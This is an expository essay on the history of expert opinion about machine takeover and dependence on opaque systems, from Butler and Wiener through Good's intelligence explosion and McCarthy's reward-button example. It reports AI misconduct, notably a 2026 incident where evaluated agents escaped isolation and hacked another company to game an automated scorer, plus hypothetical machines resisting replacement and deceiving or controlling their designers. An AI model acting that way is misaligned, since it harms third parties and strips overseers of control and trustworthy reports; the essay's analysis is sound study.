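# Early expert opinion on machine takeover and dependence on opaque systems, and the first proposals for auditing programs

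## Computers, intelligent programs and their experts up to the early 1970s

Between about 1950 and the late 1980s, computer scientists argued about two possible dangers of intelligent machines. One was takeover, the passing of effective control over human affairs from people to machines, by any route. The other was dependence, reliance on a system that its users cannot do without and cannot check or correct. The argument developed alongside artificial intelligence (AI), which British researchers often called machine intelligence. Several of the people who worried most had written the programs that concerned them.

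Donald Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, published in *Nature*, discussed both machine takeover and dependence on machines. He reported a poll of computer scientists on the risk of takeover. He also described the worry of a working party that had met at the Villa Serbelloni in Italy, which was that city dwellers might come to depend on systems that nobody could fully understand or control. He listed countermeasures only for dependence: auditing procedures for computer programs, research on programs that understand programs and on systems that understand systems, and programs that teach the users of intelligent systems.

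Seven names recur in the argument:

- Alan Turing, a British mathematician, described in 1936 the universal machine on which the theory of computing rests.
- Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.
- Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM and later at Stanford University, wrote the best-known learning program of the period, largely in his spare time.
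- I. J. Good was a British statistician who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War.
- John McCarthy gave AI its name in the mid-1950s and led the AI laboratory at Stanford.
- Joseph Weizenbaum taught computer science at MIT. He had designed the first computerized banking system, according to ben-Aaron (1985), in *Weizenbaum examines computers and society*, and he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist.
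- Donald Michie, another wartime codebreaker, worked at the University of Edinburgh, in its Department of Machine Intelligence.

### What a program was

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) gave readers of a philosophy journal a plain account of the digital computer. It has a store, which holds numbers; an executive unit, which carries out single operations such as addition; and a control, which makes the machine follow its instructions in the right order. A program is a table of instructions, held in the store as numbers alongside the data. In Turing's example, 6809430217 is an instruction to add the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302 and put the result back in 4302. The final 17 stands for the operation.

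Other instructions change the order in which the machine carries out the program. One might send the machine to the instruction in position 6707 if position 4505 contains a zero. These conditional jumps let a short program drive a very long computation. They also make the order of instructions depend on the data, so a person can read every line of a program and still be unable to say what it will do in a given case.

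Turing estimated that he produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and that sixty people working for fifty years might write a program able to pass for a human in conversation, if they threw nothing away. He wanted a quicker method and proposed teaching the machine as one teaches a child. Samuel gave much the same reason for his interest in machine learning, saying that without it a programmer has to specify the method of solution in minute detail.

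By the early 1970s, a competent chess program had about 12,000 instructions. The largest programs of any kind had more than a million, written in pieces by many people.

### What AI programs did around 1972

Most AI programs of the time were symbolic, meaning that people wrote out their rules and data structures explicitly. These programs shared a difficulty that Michie called the "combinatorial explosion", in which a program that solves a problem by trying possibilities soon has too many to try. Nearly all the skill in writing them lay in using knowledge of the subject to reduce that number.

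Samuel's program played checkers (draughts) by looking some moves ahead and scoring the positions it reached. DENDRAL, which Edward Feigenbaum and Joshua Lederberg developed at Stanford, worked out the structure of an organic molecule from its mass spectrum, a record of the fragments the molecule breaks into. For di-n-decyl ether, there were 11,428,365 conceivable structures; DENDRAL's chemical rules cut these to 22,366, and further data from nuclear magnetic resonance left one. STRIPS, at the Stanford Research Institute, combined formal logic with search to plan the movements of a robot that pushed boxes between rooms. It stored successful plans for later use.

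Programs could perform very well within narrow fields but could do little outside them. Michie wrote that DENDRAL did better than post-doctoral chemists on certain classes of compound. He also listed seven abilities that an integrated system would need, including forming its own picture of its surroundings, planning from that picture, recovering from failure and revising the picture from experience. He gave the software that had guided the Apollo spacecraft to the Moon and back a significant mark on only one of the seven. The engineers had coded a routine for every probable situation, so the computer did not need to plan. Michie argued that a trip to the tobacconist's was a harder problem, because the stairs might be blocked or the front door locked, and nobody can list all such obstacles in advance.

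Michie said that each of the seven abilities existed in at least one experimental system, and he thought a complete system at the most primitive level was "not very far off". That was optimistic, since he also called generalization from experience the least understood of the abilities. The mathematician James Lighthill was much more pessimistic in a survey for Britain's Science Research Council, published soon afterward, and British government support for the field shrank after it.

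### How Samuel's program changed its own judgement

Samuel's checkers program was the exception to hand-written rules that mattered most for the debate. His paper *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) reported that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine time, to play better than the person who wrote the program. Wiener discussed the program in his book *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), as the Chess Programming Wiki notes, and it became the standard example for both sides.

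The program could not follow every line of play to the end of the game. It looked ahead a few moves, further where captures were in prospect, and gave each position it reached a score. It then worked backwards on the assumption that it would always pick the branch with the highest score and its opponent the branch with the lowest. Everything therefore hung on the scoring formula, which in the learning version had this shape:

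$$S(b) = P(b) + w_1 f_1(b) + w_2 f_2(b) + \dots + w_{16} f_{16}(b)$$

Here $b$ is a board position and $P$ is the advantage in pieces. Each $f$ measures some other feature, such as how many squares a side can move to, and each $w$ is the weight of that feature. Samuel fixed $P$ himself. The program set the weights, including their signs, and chose which sixteen features to use from a list of 38 that Samuel supplied.

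Samuel's program had no teacher to tell it which moves were good, so it learned by comparing its own scores. A score based on looking ahead is more reliable than one taken from the current board, even when both use the same imperfect formula. The program therefore saved its score for a position, played on, and at its next turn subtracted the saved score from the new looked-ahead score. Samuel called the difference delta. If the saved score was 5 and the later one 12, delta was +7, which meant the first score was too low. Features that had raised the first score then deserved more weight, and those that had lowered it deserved less.

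The program did not alter the weights directly. For each feature it kept a running correlation $C$ between the sign of that feature's contribution and the sign of delta, and updated it after each move:

$$C_{\text{new}} = C_{\text{old}} + \frac{s - C_{\text{old}}}{N}$$

with $s$ equal to +1 if the two signs agreed and −1 if they did not. $N$ began at 16, so that a single move could not swing the figure wildly, and stopped growing at 256, so that recent games kept some influence. The feature with the largest correlation received the maximum weight and the others received proportionately smaller ones, in powers of two. A negative correlation reversed the feature's sign. After every move the weakest feature got a mark against it, and at eight marks the program sent it to the bottom of the reserve list and brought in a replacement from the top.

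The program practised by playing against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha revised its formula during the game, while Beta kept the same one throughout. If Alpha won, Beta adopted Alpha's formula. If Alpha lost three times, the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero, a crude way to force a change when its formula had stopped improving.

The program played extremely poorly in the first seven games of the first trial. By the third set of seven, fairly good amateurs found it "tricky but beatable", and by the end of the 28 games observers rated it a better-than-average player. It still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner, which a beginner can learn from a book. Later versions were much better, and Michie put the program at the level of a good county player, but it could not match masters. Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers.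 II* (1967) reports a 1965 match in which the world champion, W. F. Hellman, won all four games played by mail and drew one hurried game across the board.

Much of the program never changed. Samuel wrote the list of features and found no satisfactory way for the program to invent new features. He also fixed its aim. He observed that if he had reversed the sign of the piece advantage, the program would have played "give-away" checkers and become better at losing as it learned. The learning procedure improves play toward whatever aim the sign specifies, and does not check whether the programmer intended that sign.

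### Takeover and dependence

The fears of machine takeover and of dependence on opaque systems are both older than the computer. The English writer Samuel Butler argued in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter printed in 1863 by the *Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, that people were breeding their own successors, and that man would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. He half-seriously proposed destroying every machine at once, and added that if this was impossible then "our servitude has commenced in good earnest". E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909) describes people who live underground in single rooms while a worldwide Machine supplies their air, food, light and conversation. Its long-dead builders left full directions, and each of their successors has mastered a portion, but no one is left "who understood the monster as a whole". When the Machine's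 repair apparatus breaks down, the inhabitants can only complain to committees until the Machine fails and they die.

Butler's letter is about machines taking over, while Forster's story is mostly about people depending on them. Takeover requires machines that can direct affairs, and none existed in 1972, so arguments about it had to rely on extrapolation. But people can depend on a machine that has no intelligence at all. A payroll program decides nothing of importance, yet a firm may be unable to pay its staff without it and unable to find out why it gets their pay wrong. Michie expected the backbone of the systems that would run a city's telephones, electricity, police and banking to develop "by straightforward elaboration of conventional computing technology", with planning and decision-taking added later from AI research.

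A machine might also gain control even though its makers understood perfectly well how it worked. But machine takeover and dependence on opaque systems reinforce each other. Butler had already seen that people who cannot switch a machine off have lost some control over it, whether or not it has any aims.

### Three ways a program becomes opaque

A system is opaque when the people responsible for it cannot explain or predict its behaviour from its parts. In this period, a system could become opaque because it was large, because many people had patched it over the years, or because it learned.

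The simplest cause of opacity is size. Even if each instruction in a million-instruction program is clear, one person may be unable to hold enough of them in mind to see how they act together. Joining separate systems makes this worse, and Michie's working party expected a city's various networks to merge into "total systems".

As programs are patched, the reasons behind their code are also lost. Programmers correct a fault or add a feature, then move to other jobs, and their successors build on changes they only partly understand. After some years nobody remembers why a given line is there or what will break if it is removed. Weizenbaum (1972) stressed this concern to readers of *Science* in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*. The problem can affect small programs as well as large ones, and good records help only while somebody maintains and reads them.

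Learning makes a program opaque in another way, because no person wrote some of what governs its behaviour. Before anyone had built a real learning program, Turing wrote that the teacher of such a machine "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where people aim for a clear mental picture of the machine's state at each moment, though they achieve it only "with a struggle".

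Samuel's work shows that even a small program can learn things its author could not predict. He wrote all of its instructions, which numbered fewer than 7,000, including about 650 for learning by generalization. Yet during those first 28 games at least twenty different features held the largest weight at one time or another, and two returned to the top of the list with their signs reversed. Samuel could print the leading weights at any time, but he could not have predicted them. Because many of the features overlapped, a large weight did not prove that a feature mattered in itself. This version was still relatively easy to interpret, since it used only sixteen weights at a time, each attached to a feature that a person had named. In the 1967 version, he replaced the weighted sum with "signature tables", which record how whole groups of features behave in combination and are harder to interpret.

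Many people at the time denied that any of this could happen, arguing that a computer does only what its programmer tells it. Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, called this belief false in *Why Programming Is a Good Medium for Expressing Poorly Understood and Sloppily-Formulated Ideas* (1967). He argued that it confuses form with content, because the programmer must obey a rigid grammar but can use it to express ideas as vague as he likes. Michie thought that Samuel's program had helped to discredit the cruder versions of the belief.

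How opaque a program is also depends on what an examiner can see. Turing had set up a program on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and, given one sixteen-figure number, returned another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the result for an untried number. Turing could work out the result because he had the instructions. Someone who sees only inputs and outputs may therefore fail to understand even a tiny program that its author fully understands. With a learning program, even an author who has the full listing may be unable to explain its behaviour.

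Rosenberg's MIT master's thesis, *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (1980), argued that how incomprehensible a system is and how much people need to trust it are strongly related. In 1972, the systems people had to trust in this way were in banks, airlines and government offices, and had become opaque because of their size and patching. Programs that learned were still mostly playing games in the laboratory.

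## Takeover by a machine that does what it was told

Wiener used Samuel's checkers program, which controlled nothing outside a game, as the main example in a warning about human affairs in general. His argument applies to a machine that learns, works fast and pursues a goal that its owners stated badly, even if the machine does not want power and is no more intelligent than people. Wiener developed the argument over about fifteen years, starting from a question about governments.

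### Dubarle's machine to govern

In December 1948, a few weeks after Wiener's book *Cybernetics* appeared, the Dominican friar Dominique Dubarle reviewed it in the French newspaper *Le Monde*. Triclot's *La machine à gouverner* (2010) treats the review as a dystopia from the birth of computing. Pièces et main d'œuvre, a French group hostile to automation, reprinted the review in its pamphlet *Règne machinal* (2021).

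Dubarle started from machines that engineers had built or could soon build. Anti-aircraft predictors already estimated where a pilot under fire would be moments later. He thought a machine could run a postal-cheque centre, and another could play chess without missing a mate in three. He then asked whether a state could have a similar machine for the economy and public opinion. It would collect figures on production and markets, allow for the average psychology of the population, and work out the likely result of each measure the government could take.

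He described the consequences in terms of game theory, in which the mathematician John von Neumann had studied how players should choose their moves against one another. A state with such a machine would be the shrewdest player in every contest and the only one able to coordinate them all. By playing well, and without violence, it could leave everyone else with a choice between almost immediate ruin and cooperation with its plan.

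Dubarle did not expect this soon, because the volume of information was too great and people change the rules of human affairs as they react to results. He gave the example of the Gallup poll, which had just failed to foresee President Truman's election. He thought predictions would become stable only if most people were unaware of the game or willing to leave it to a few leaders, and so did not react to the machine.

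Wiener discussed the review in *The Human Use of Human Beings* in 1950. He thought Dubarle's machine was far too crude to gain control by itself, but he feared the people who might use it to increase their control over everyone else. Two years later he still denied that machines threatened humanity through a will of their own, and wrote that the dangers were "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, called this complacency and attributed it partly to Wiener's belief that computers would always be severely limited.

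### Wiener's argument in 1960

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) cited a machine that had learned to beat the man who programmed it as evidence against the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put in. Many people inferred from this belief that they could always interrupt a machine and change its policy, so they dismissed Butler's prediction that machines would take control.

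Wiener began his reply with machines that learn. A checkers machine with a fixed scoring formula plays rigidly, so an opponent who finds its weak point can exploit it every time. A machine that revises its formula may stop losing to the same tactic. Wiener reported that such machines could clearly outplay their programmers after 10 to 20 hours, and concluded that they had escaped the programmers' "completely effective control". He also expected machines to learn at higher levels. A machine might revise its policy for a whole game, or determine how much of the past record was still relevant to that policy. At each level, the machine draws on a longer history and the designer understands less about how it reaches its conclusions. Wiener saw no foreseeable limit to the number of levels.

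This part of the argument shows less than Wiener claimed. Samuel could lose a game to his program and still stop it whenever he liked, so the example shows only that he could not foresee what it would learn.

Wiener also argued that even if people could eventually understand every machine they make, they might do so only after the machine had finished its task, or even generations later, when their criticism would be useless. The machine would not have to be cleverer than people for this to happen, just as a car can hit a wall because its driver reacts too slowly.

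He also distinguished the power to stop a machine from the information needed to use that power. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles and motor nerves, but he cannot stand because he does not sense his body's position. Similarly, the operator of a fast machine may have a working switch but not know when to press it.

The machine's purpose matters because a learning machine improves at whatever its rules define as success. Wiener's example was nuclear war. Nobody could train a machine on real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity, and the weapons would have changed in the meantime, so the machine would have to learn from a war game. If the game's rules for victory left out something the country valued, the machine might find a policy that won on points but destroyed everything else, including the country. A better learning procedure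 would not correct this, and might find the disastrous policy sooner.

Finally, people may discover the mistake too late. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner may go bankrupt with an enormous stock of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that people who use a machine they cannot interrupt in time had better be sure that its purpose is what they "really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

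These points amount to a serious danger only in combination. Speed does no harm if the purpose is right, and people can correct a wrong purpose if the machine is slow and they can see what it is doing. The bottle factory suggests that Wiener's argument applies to slow machines too. Anyone could count the bottles, and six months is plenty of time to visit a warehouse. The owner fails because the damage builds up faster than news of it reaches him, although a weekly stock count would have saved the business.

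### The time problem in numbers

An invented example shows how quickly a reviewer can fall behind. Suppose that a machine approves or refuses payments at a rate of 10 a second, or 36,000 an hour. One person reviews its decisions and needs a minute for each, which makes 60 an hour. If $m$ is the machine's hourly rate, $r$ the reviewer's and $t$ the time in hours, the backlog is

$$B(t) = (m - r)\,t$$

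After one hour, 35,940 decisions are waiting for review. If the machine then stops, the reviewer needs another 599 hours to clear them, or about fifteen 40-hour weeks.

If the machine keeps running, the delay grows. Suppose it starts making a particular mistake after one minute, at its 600th decision. A reviewer who checks the decisions in order reaches that one after 10 hours, and by then the machine has made 360,000. Keeping up would take 600 reviewers. The owners could instead make every payment wait for approval, but that would slow the machine to 60 decisions an hour and remove most of the reason for having it.

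Checking a random sample works much better when mistakes are common. If one decision in a hundred is wrong, a reviewer who checks 60 random decisions an hour has about a 45% chance of seeing a mistake in the first hour and about a 99% chance within eight hours. But if the machine makes a single disastrous decision among the 36,000 in an hour, the reviewer has only a 1 in 600 chance of checking it. Sampling is therefore a reasonable safeguard for payments, which a bank can usually reverse, but a poor one for missile launches. All these figures also assume that the reviewer can recognise a bad decision within a minute, which is harder if the machine has found a policy that its designers never considered.

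### Samuel's refutation

Samuel replied in *Science* in September 1960. He knew the program better than anyone, and he thought Wiener had drawn the wrong lesson from it. In the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel*, he compares belief in an independent machine to belief in genies and magic. He wrote that a machine "does not possess a will" and that, apart from an occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that has not gone in.

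Samuel also argued that a machine's apparent intentions are either those the programmer specified in advance or subsidiary ones that follow from them by rules the programmer also specified. This covers learning programs too, since Samuel had written the procedure his program used to set its weights. He argued that a machine can do nothing until someone has instructed it how to proceed, and that anyone who thinks otherwise must either believe in magic or believe that human will is an illusion and that people are as mechanical as machines.

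Much of this is right. A result can be unpredictable without being independent of the people who asked for it. People don't know the product of two long numbers before working it out, but they don't think a calculator chose the answer. A checkers program's surprising moves are no reason to expect it to start pursuing a goal other than winning at checkers. Samuel's position also leaves responsibility with people, as Wiener wanted.

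Samuel's refutation does damage one part of Wiener's article, the comparison of machines to slaves. Wiener argued that owners want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. A clever Greek slave, he wrote, must often have dominated his less intelligent Roman master. But a slave has purposes of his own before anyone gives him an order, and Wiener gave no reason to think a machine does. Samuel would have won the argument if Wiener's case had depended on this comparison, but it did not.

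The bottle factory story does not depend on the machine having a will. The only intention in it is the owner's, and he goes bankrupt even though the machine follows his instructions from start to finish. The disastrous policy in the war game is likewise what Samuel called a subsidiary intention, since it follows from the stated aim by the stated rules. Samuel himself had described a harmless case when he pointed out that reversing one sign would have made his program learn to lose. A reader can therefore accept everything Samuel wrote about will and instructions and still agree with Wiener's warning. Answering the warning would require showing that programmers can state their purposes completely, or that they will notice their mistakes in time to correct them, and neither follows from machines having no will.

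Someone on Samuel's side could still object that this is bad programming, not a takeover. The objection works for the bottle factory, where the owner loses his money but the machine does not rule him. It is much weaker for a machine that controls nuclear weapons or runs Dubarle's state, because people might be unable to take back control before the harm was done. The remaining disagreement is whether people would give a machine that sort of authority before they knew how to state what they wanted from it.

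In his 1981 comments, Samuel wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and that Wiener's fears had proved "largely unjustified". He also observed that people had mainly used computers to store and process information. Computers' record up to then is therefore weak evidence against Wiener, who had warned about learning machines with the power to take irreversible actions.

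### Wiener's reply and his remedies

In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener answered the objection that a designer builds all of a machine's intelligence into it. He agreed that this was true in one sense, but denied that the designer must have foreseen all of the machine's habits. Wiener argued that if Samuel had foreseen all the habits of his checkers program, he should have had no trouble beating it, but for a time it beat him fairly consistently. Wiener also reported that Samuel was no expert at checkers and was able to win again after a little more instruction and practice, which weakens the example.

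The book emphasizes the difficulty of saying what one wants more than the article does. Wiener retold W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple use a magic talisman to wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death in a factory accident. He expected automation to carry out requests just as literally, even when people should have asked for something else.

Wiener also explained why people would be tempted to give machines poorly chosen goals. A machine can learn a task only if there is a "clear-cut, objective criterion of merit", as there is in checkers, where the winner is never in doubt. He compared economic life, where the rules change every ten years or so, to the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*, in which the Queen of Hearts keeps changing the rules. Someone who wants a machine to learn such a task has to give it a simpler criterion that it can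 score, and the machine will ignore whatever that criterion leaves out.

People usually get what they want by checking how things are going and turning back if necessary. Wiener thought the danger much greater when this feedback is built into a machine that nobody can inspect until it has reached its final goal. He would have hated to ride in the first self-steering car unless it had a handle with which he could take over. He was less impressed by "failsafe" devices, which make a machine fail harmlessly, because they do little against a danger that nobody has thought of. An engineer can design a pump to empty itself instead of exploding when it breaks down, but only after recognising that it might explode.

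His most practical proposal was to keep a human critic inside the system. He doubted that linguists would soon find formal rules for a good translation, so he suggested that a translating machine offer several versions of each sentence for an expert to choose from. The expert would begin criticising early in the process and would also teach the machine. He wanted doctors to keep a similar role in diagnosis, and warned that a medical machine working without them would sooner or later cause many deaths.

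This solves the problem of purpose well, because the translator can judge quality without fully defining it. It works less well for the problem of time. A text can wait for its translator, but the reviewer in the payments example sees one decision in 600. Wiener thought no suitable critic existed for nuclear war, since nobody had experienced a war in which both sides used atomic weapons.

He suspected that some people would want to hand over such decisions anyway, partly to avoid responsibility by leaving a dangerous choice to a device that they could not fully understand but presumed to be objective. His argument thus returned to the people in charge, whom he had seen as the danger when he first discussed Dubarle.

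### Attitudes among computer specialists and the press

In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) told an audience of social scientists that the field was "neither a myth nor a threat to man". He described its aim as developing methods for problems that people ought to delegate to machines.

Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation surveyed the wider range of opinion in *Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines*, an essay in the 1963 anthology *Computers and Thought*. He hoped to improve the climate for research, and dealt mainly with arguments that machines could not be intelligent, including the familiar one that they do only what people tell them. He proposed thinking of intelligence as a continuum with many dimensions, on which both people and machines have a place. Wiener is hard to fit into this debate because he agreed with the enthusiasts that machines could be original, and this was what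 worried him.

The press tended to conflate different fears. In the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) mentioned the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein's monster in the same sentence as examples of creations that overwhelm their makers. The monster turns on the man who made it, but the apprentice's broom nearly drowns him by carrying out his order to fetch water. Samuel's refutation is a good reply to the fear of a machine that rebels, but Wiener was mostly writing about machines that do harm by following orders.

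### The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the agents' messages and recorded reasoning for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which required them to break into software through a specified flaw and used an automated scorer to judge the result. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them. This supports Wiener's point about purpose, since the agents pursued the score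 at the expense of what the test was for. But they were not literal-minded like the broom, because their reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task. The investigation did not cover how training had produced this behaviour. The case also strongly supports Wiener's point about speed. On 11 July the agents found a way to exploit Hugging Face's server in the early morning and were running their own code on its machines that afternoon. The investigators later had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The evidence that the agents outplayed their designers is mixed, since they got around the isolation but found no general way to fool the scorer during the period under investigation. The case only partly supports Wiener's fear that people would be too late to intervene. They were too late to prevent the break-in,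 and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued afterwards, but Hugging Face cut off the agents' access to its infrastructure on 13 July.

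## Takeover by a machine that improves itself

Wiener's argument applied even to machines no cleverer than their owners. Turing had considered machines cleverer than people in two BBC radio talks in 1951, and I. J. Good later argued that such a machine, once built, would design better ones and leave people far behind.

### Turing's radio talks

Turing (1951), in *Can digital computers think?*, broadcast on 15 May, discussed Ada Lovelace's remark that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer planned in the nineteenth century, could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. He agreed that a machine follows its orders, but argued that the people giving them need not know what the consequences will be, just as a gardener can plant a seed without understanding germination.

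He then asked where people would be if a machine thought more intelligently than they did. Even if they could keep it subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", he thought they should feel greatly humbled as a species. He compared this with the possibility that pigs or rats might supersede people, which troubles nobody because it seems millions of years away. He thought the danger from machines was much closer, "remote but not astronomically remote", and would almost certainly come within the next millennium if it came at all.

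Turing (1951) went further in the second talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, given on a discussion programme that the BBC produced in Manchester. He said that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another, so they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". He thought people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon* (1872), the novel in which Butler developed the idea of his 1863 letter. Turing added that intellectuals would oppose the machines for fear of losing their jobs, but would probably find plenty to do in trying to understand what the machines were saying.

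Turing was partly teasing his listeners, and historians disagree about how seriously he meant his argument. He did not explain how being better at thinking would give machines control over human affairs. He imagined machines getting ahead much as people do, by learning and talking, and Good added that they might also design their own successors.

### Good's intelligence explosion

Good (1959) wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, a report for IBM, that people could put a good enough machine to work designing an even better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. He thought the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

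Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good described a route to such a machine. He noted that the human baby took billions of years to evolve, only about a million of them in human form, and inferred that the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times more than the lizard machine, but one with that of a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than one matching an ordinary baby. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was constructed and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

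Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument its best-known form. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

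The definition supports the first step but does not justify the word "unquestionably". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that each improvement may be harder to find than the last, or that research may have to wait for something intelligence alone does not supply, such as computing power for experiments. A machine might take a year to design a slightly better one, which might then need two years to make the next slight improvement. The editor of the volume containing Good's 1962 essay also wrote in a note that some scientific problems might hold up a very good artificial intelligence for a very long time.

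Good also defines the machine by comparing it with one person at a time. Thousands of people design computers, using factories and laboratories to test their ideas, so a machine that outdoes each of them may still do less than all of them together. Copying the machine would help if people could afford enough copies.

Good accepted that machines' abilities might have a ceiling, leaving them extremely useful for finding information but uninspired by the standards of gifted people. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed. His dates for an ultraintelligent machine were wrong. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

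### The condition that the machine be docile

I. J. Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, but only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". According to a Gizmodo article, people who quote the passage almost always leave out this condition.

This condition is demanding because a machine that honestly explains how to control it is already under control in at least one important respect, so only people who have solved part of the problem can get the advice. They would also have to judge the advice, and if the machine is far more intelligent than they are, they may be unable to tell a sound method of control from one that only looks sound.

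The condition must also hold for every later machine. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design their successors, and he declined to guess what principles they would use. People might examine the first machine carefully but not know how to examine the fifth. Suppose, for illustration, that each machine has a 99% chance of producing a successor as docile as itself. The chance that fifty successors in a row are all docile is then $0.99^{50}$, or about 60%. The chance would be higher if each machine checked its successors more carefully than people could, which is probably the best defence of Good's position. But this defence still depends on the first machine being docile.

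The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge thought Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of his argument. In *Technological Singularity* he wrote that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. The comparison has the same weakness as Wiener's comparison with slaves. The builders of the first machine would have some say in its aims, whereas rabbits did not design people or choose what people would want.

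### Good's view of the social effects

Good was more hopeful than his talk of extermination suggests. The 1965 paper begins by saying that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. In the 1962 essay, medicine advances greatly every month while human scientists play a secondary role. The machines also cause unemployment by designing efficient robots, and overpopulation by eliminating disease. They would have to compensate by making useful political and economic suggestions. Good joked that people would follow sensible suggestions if the machines came in "impressive status-acquiring boxes".

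Control could pass to machines in this way without any force. Even if the machines only give advice, people who routinely follow advice they cannot assess have stopped making the decisions themselves.

Good wanted only one such machine to exist eventually, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. He supposed that if America and Russia built the first two, the machines would meet at a summit conference and decide to join together. He called this a possible route to world government. He did not discuss what would happen if the single machine had a mistaken aim, with no rival machine to expose or oppose it.

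He also noticed that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a better one, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. He treated the machine's reluctance as an obstacle to progress, but a machine that resists replacement has the same reason to resist Turing's power switch, and making it larger would hardly help. Good (1970) later suggested that people start an association to deal with the dangers.

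### McCarthy's letter to Michie

On 21 April 1972, John McCarthy wrote to Michie to explain the position he would take at the Villa Serbelloni meeting. In most of the letter's eleven numbered points, he tries to reassure people.

He began by agreeing that people could probably make programs more intelligent than humans in every way. Nobody knew how long this would take, because some fundamental discoveries were still missing. It might take five years or five hundred, and might need a stroke of genius like Newton's or Einstein's.

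McCarthy then rejected the science-fiction picture of robots and people as equal partners, because a machine equal to a person would become much more intelligent with just the next generation of computer. This argument is simpler than Good's, since human engineers could build the new computer and the machine would not have to design anything. But it assumes that faster hardware produces much greater intelligence, and a program with poor methods might only make the same mistakes sooner.

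He also thought it unlikely that robots would develop human-like goals such as freedom or power, because someone would have to deliberately program the complexity of human motivation. He thought it was easier and better to program computers to tell people how to achieve goals subject to constraints. This argument is close to Samuel's reply to Wiener and has the same limit, because the programmer must still think of all the constraints.

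McCarthy answered that people could devise adequate safeguards. He thought they would understand the consequences of an action before taking it on a computer's advice, and that AI would help them understand the alternatives much better. He therefore thought it unlikely that people would hand decisions to computers and be surprised by the results. His argument holds if the program predicts well, reports everything that matters to its users and leaves them time to read the report. Wiener had already given reasons to doubt that they would have time.

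Two of his points concern effects short of takeover. He wrote that the largest unknown was how AI would affect human motivation, and he asked whether people with unlimited knowledge and power would want to occupy the whole galaxy. Less advanced AI seemed to him much like any other productivity gain, with smaller social consequences than the home computer terminal would have. He thought humanity had too many urgent problems to keep AI out of science for the sake of the challenge, the way mountaineers decline to land on a summit by helicopter. He ended by doubting whether the conference would be useful at all.

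### The reward button

In the letter, McCarthy said he wanted researchers to understand the nature of intelligence and then program computers accordingly, which he thought was the approach most likely to succeed. The alternative was to build a system that improves itself without people understanding the improvements. He warned that this might be dangerous if done "without precautions and understanding".

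His example was a machine programmed to get its designer to press a reward button. Controlling the designer might be easier for the machine than catering to his whims. He added that work of this kind was still too primitive to be dangerous.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the machine tries different ways of behaving and repeats whatever gets the most button presses. When it does the designer's tasks well, he presses the button for 60 tasks out of 100, because he is hard to please. When it flatters him or hides its mistakes, he presses it for 75. If it could threaten him or work the button itself, it would get 100. The learning procedure counts presses but doesn't record the reasons for them, so the machine moves from good work to deception and then to control as it becomes capable of each.

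This example undercuts one of McCarthy's own reassurances, that a machine would not want power unless somebody deliberately programmed it to. Nobody programs this machine to want power, but it wants presses, and power over its designer is a way to get them. The example does not strictly contradict McCarthy, who had denied only that machines would develop *human-like* goals. But the designer is in the same danger whether the machine values control for its own sake or uses it to get something else.

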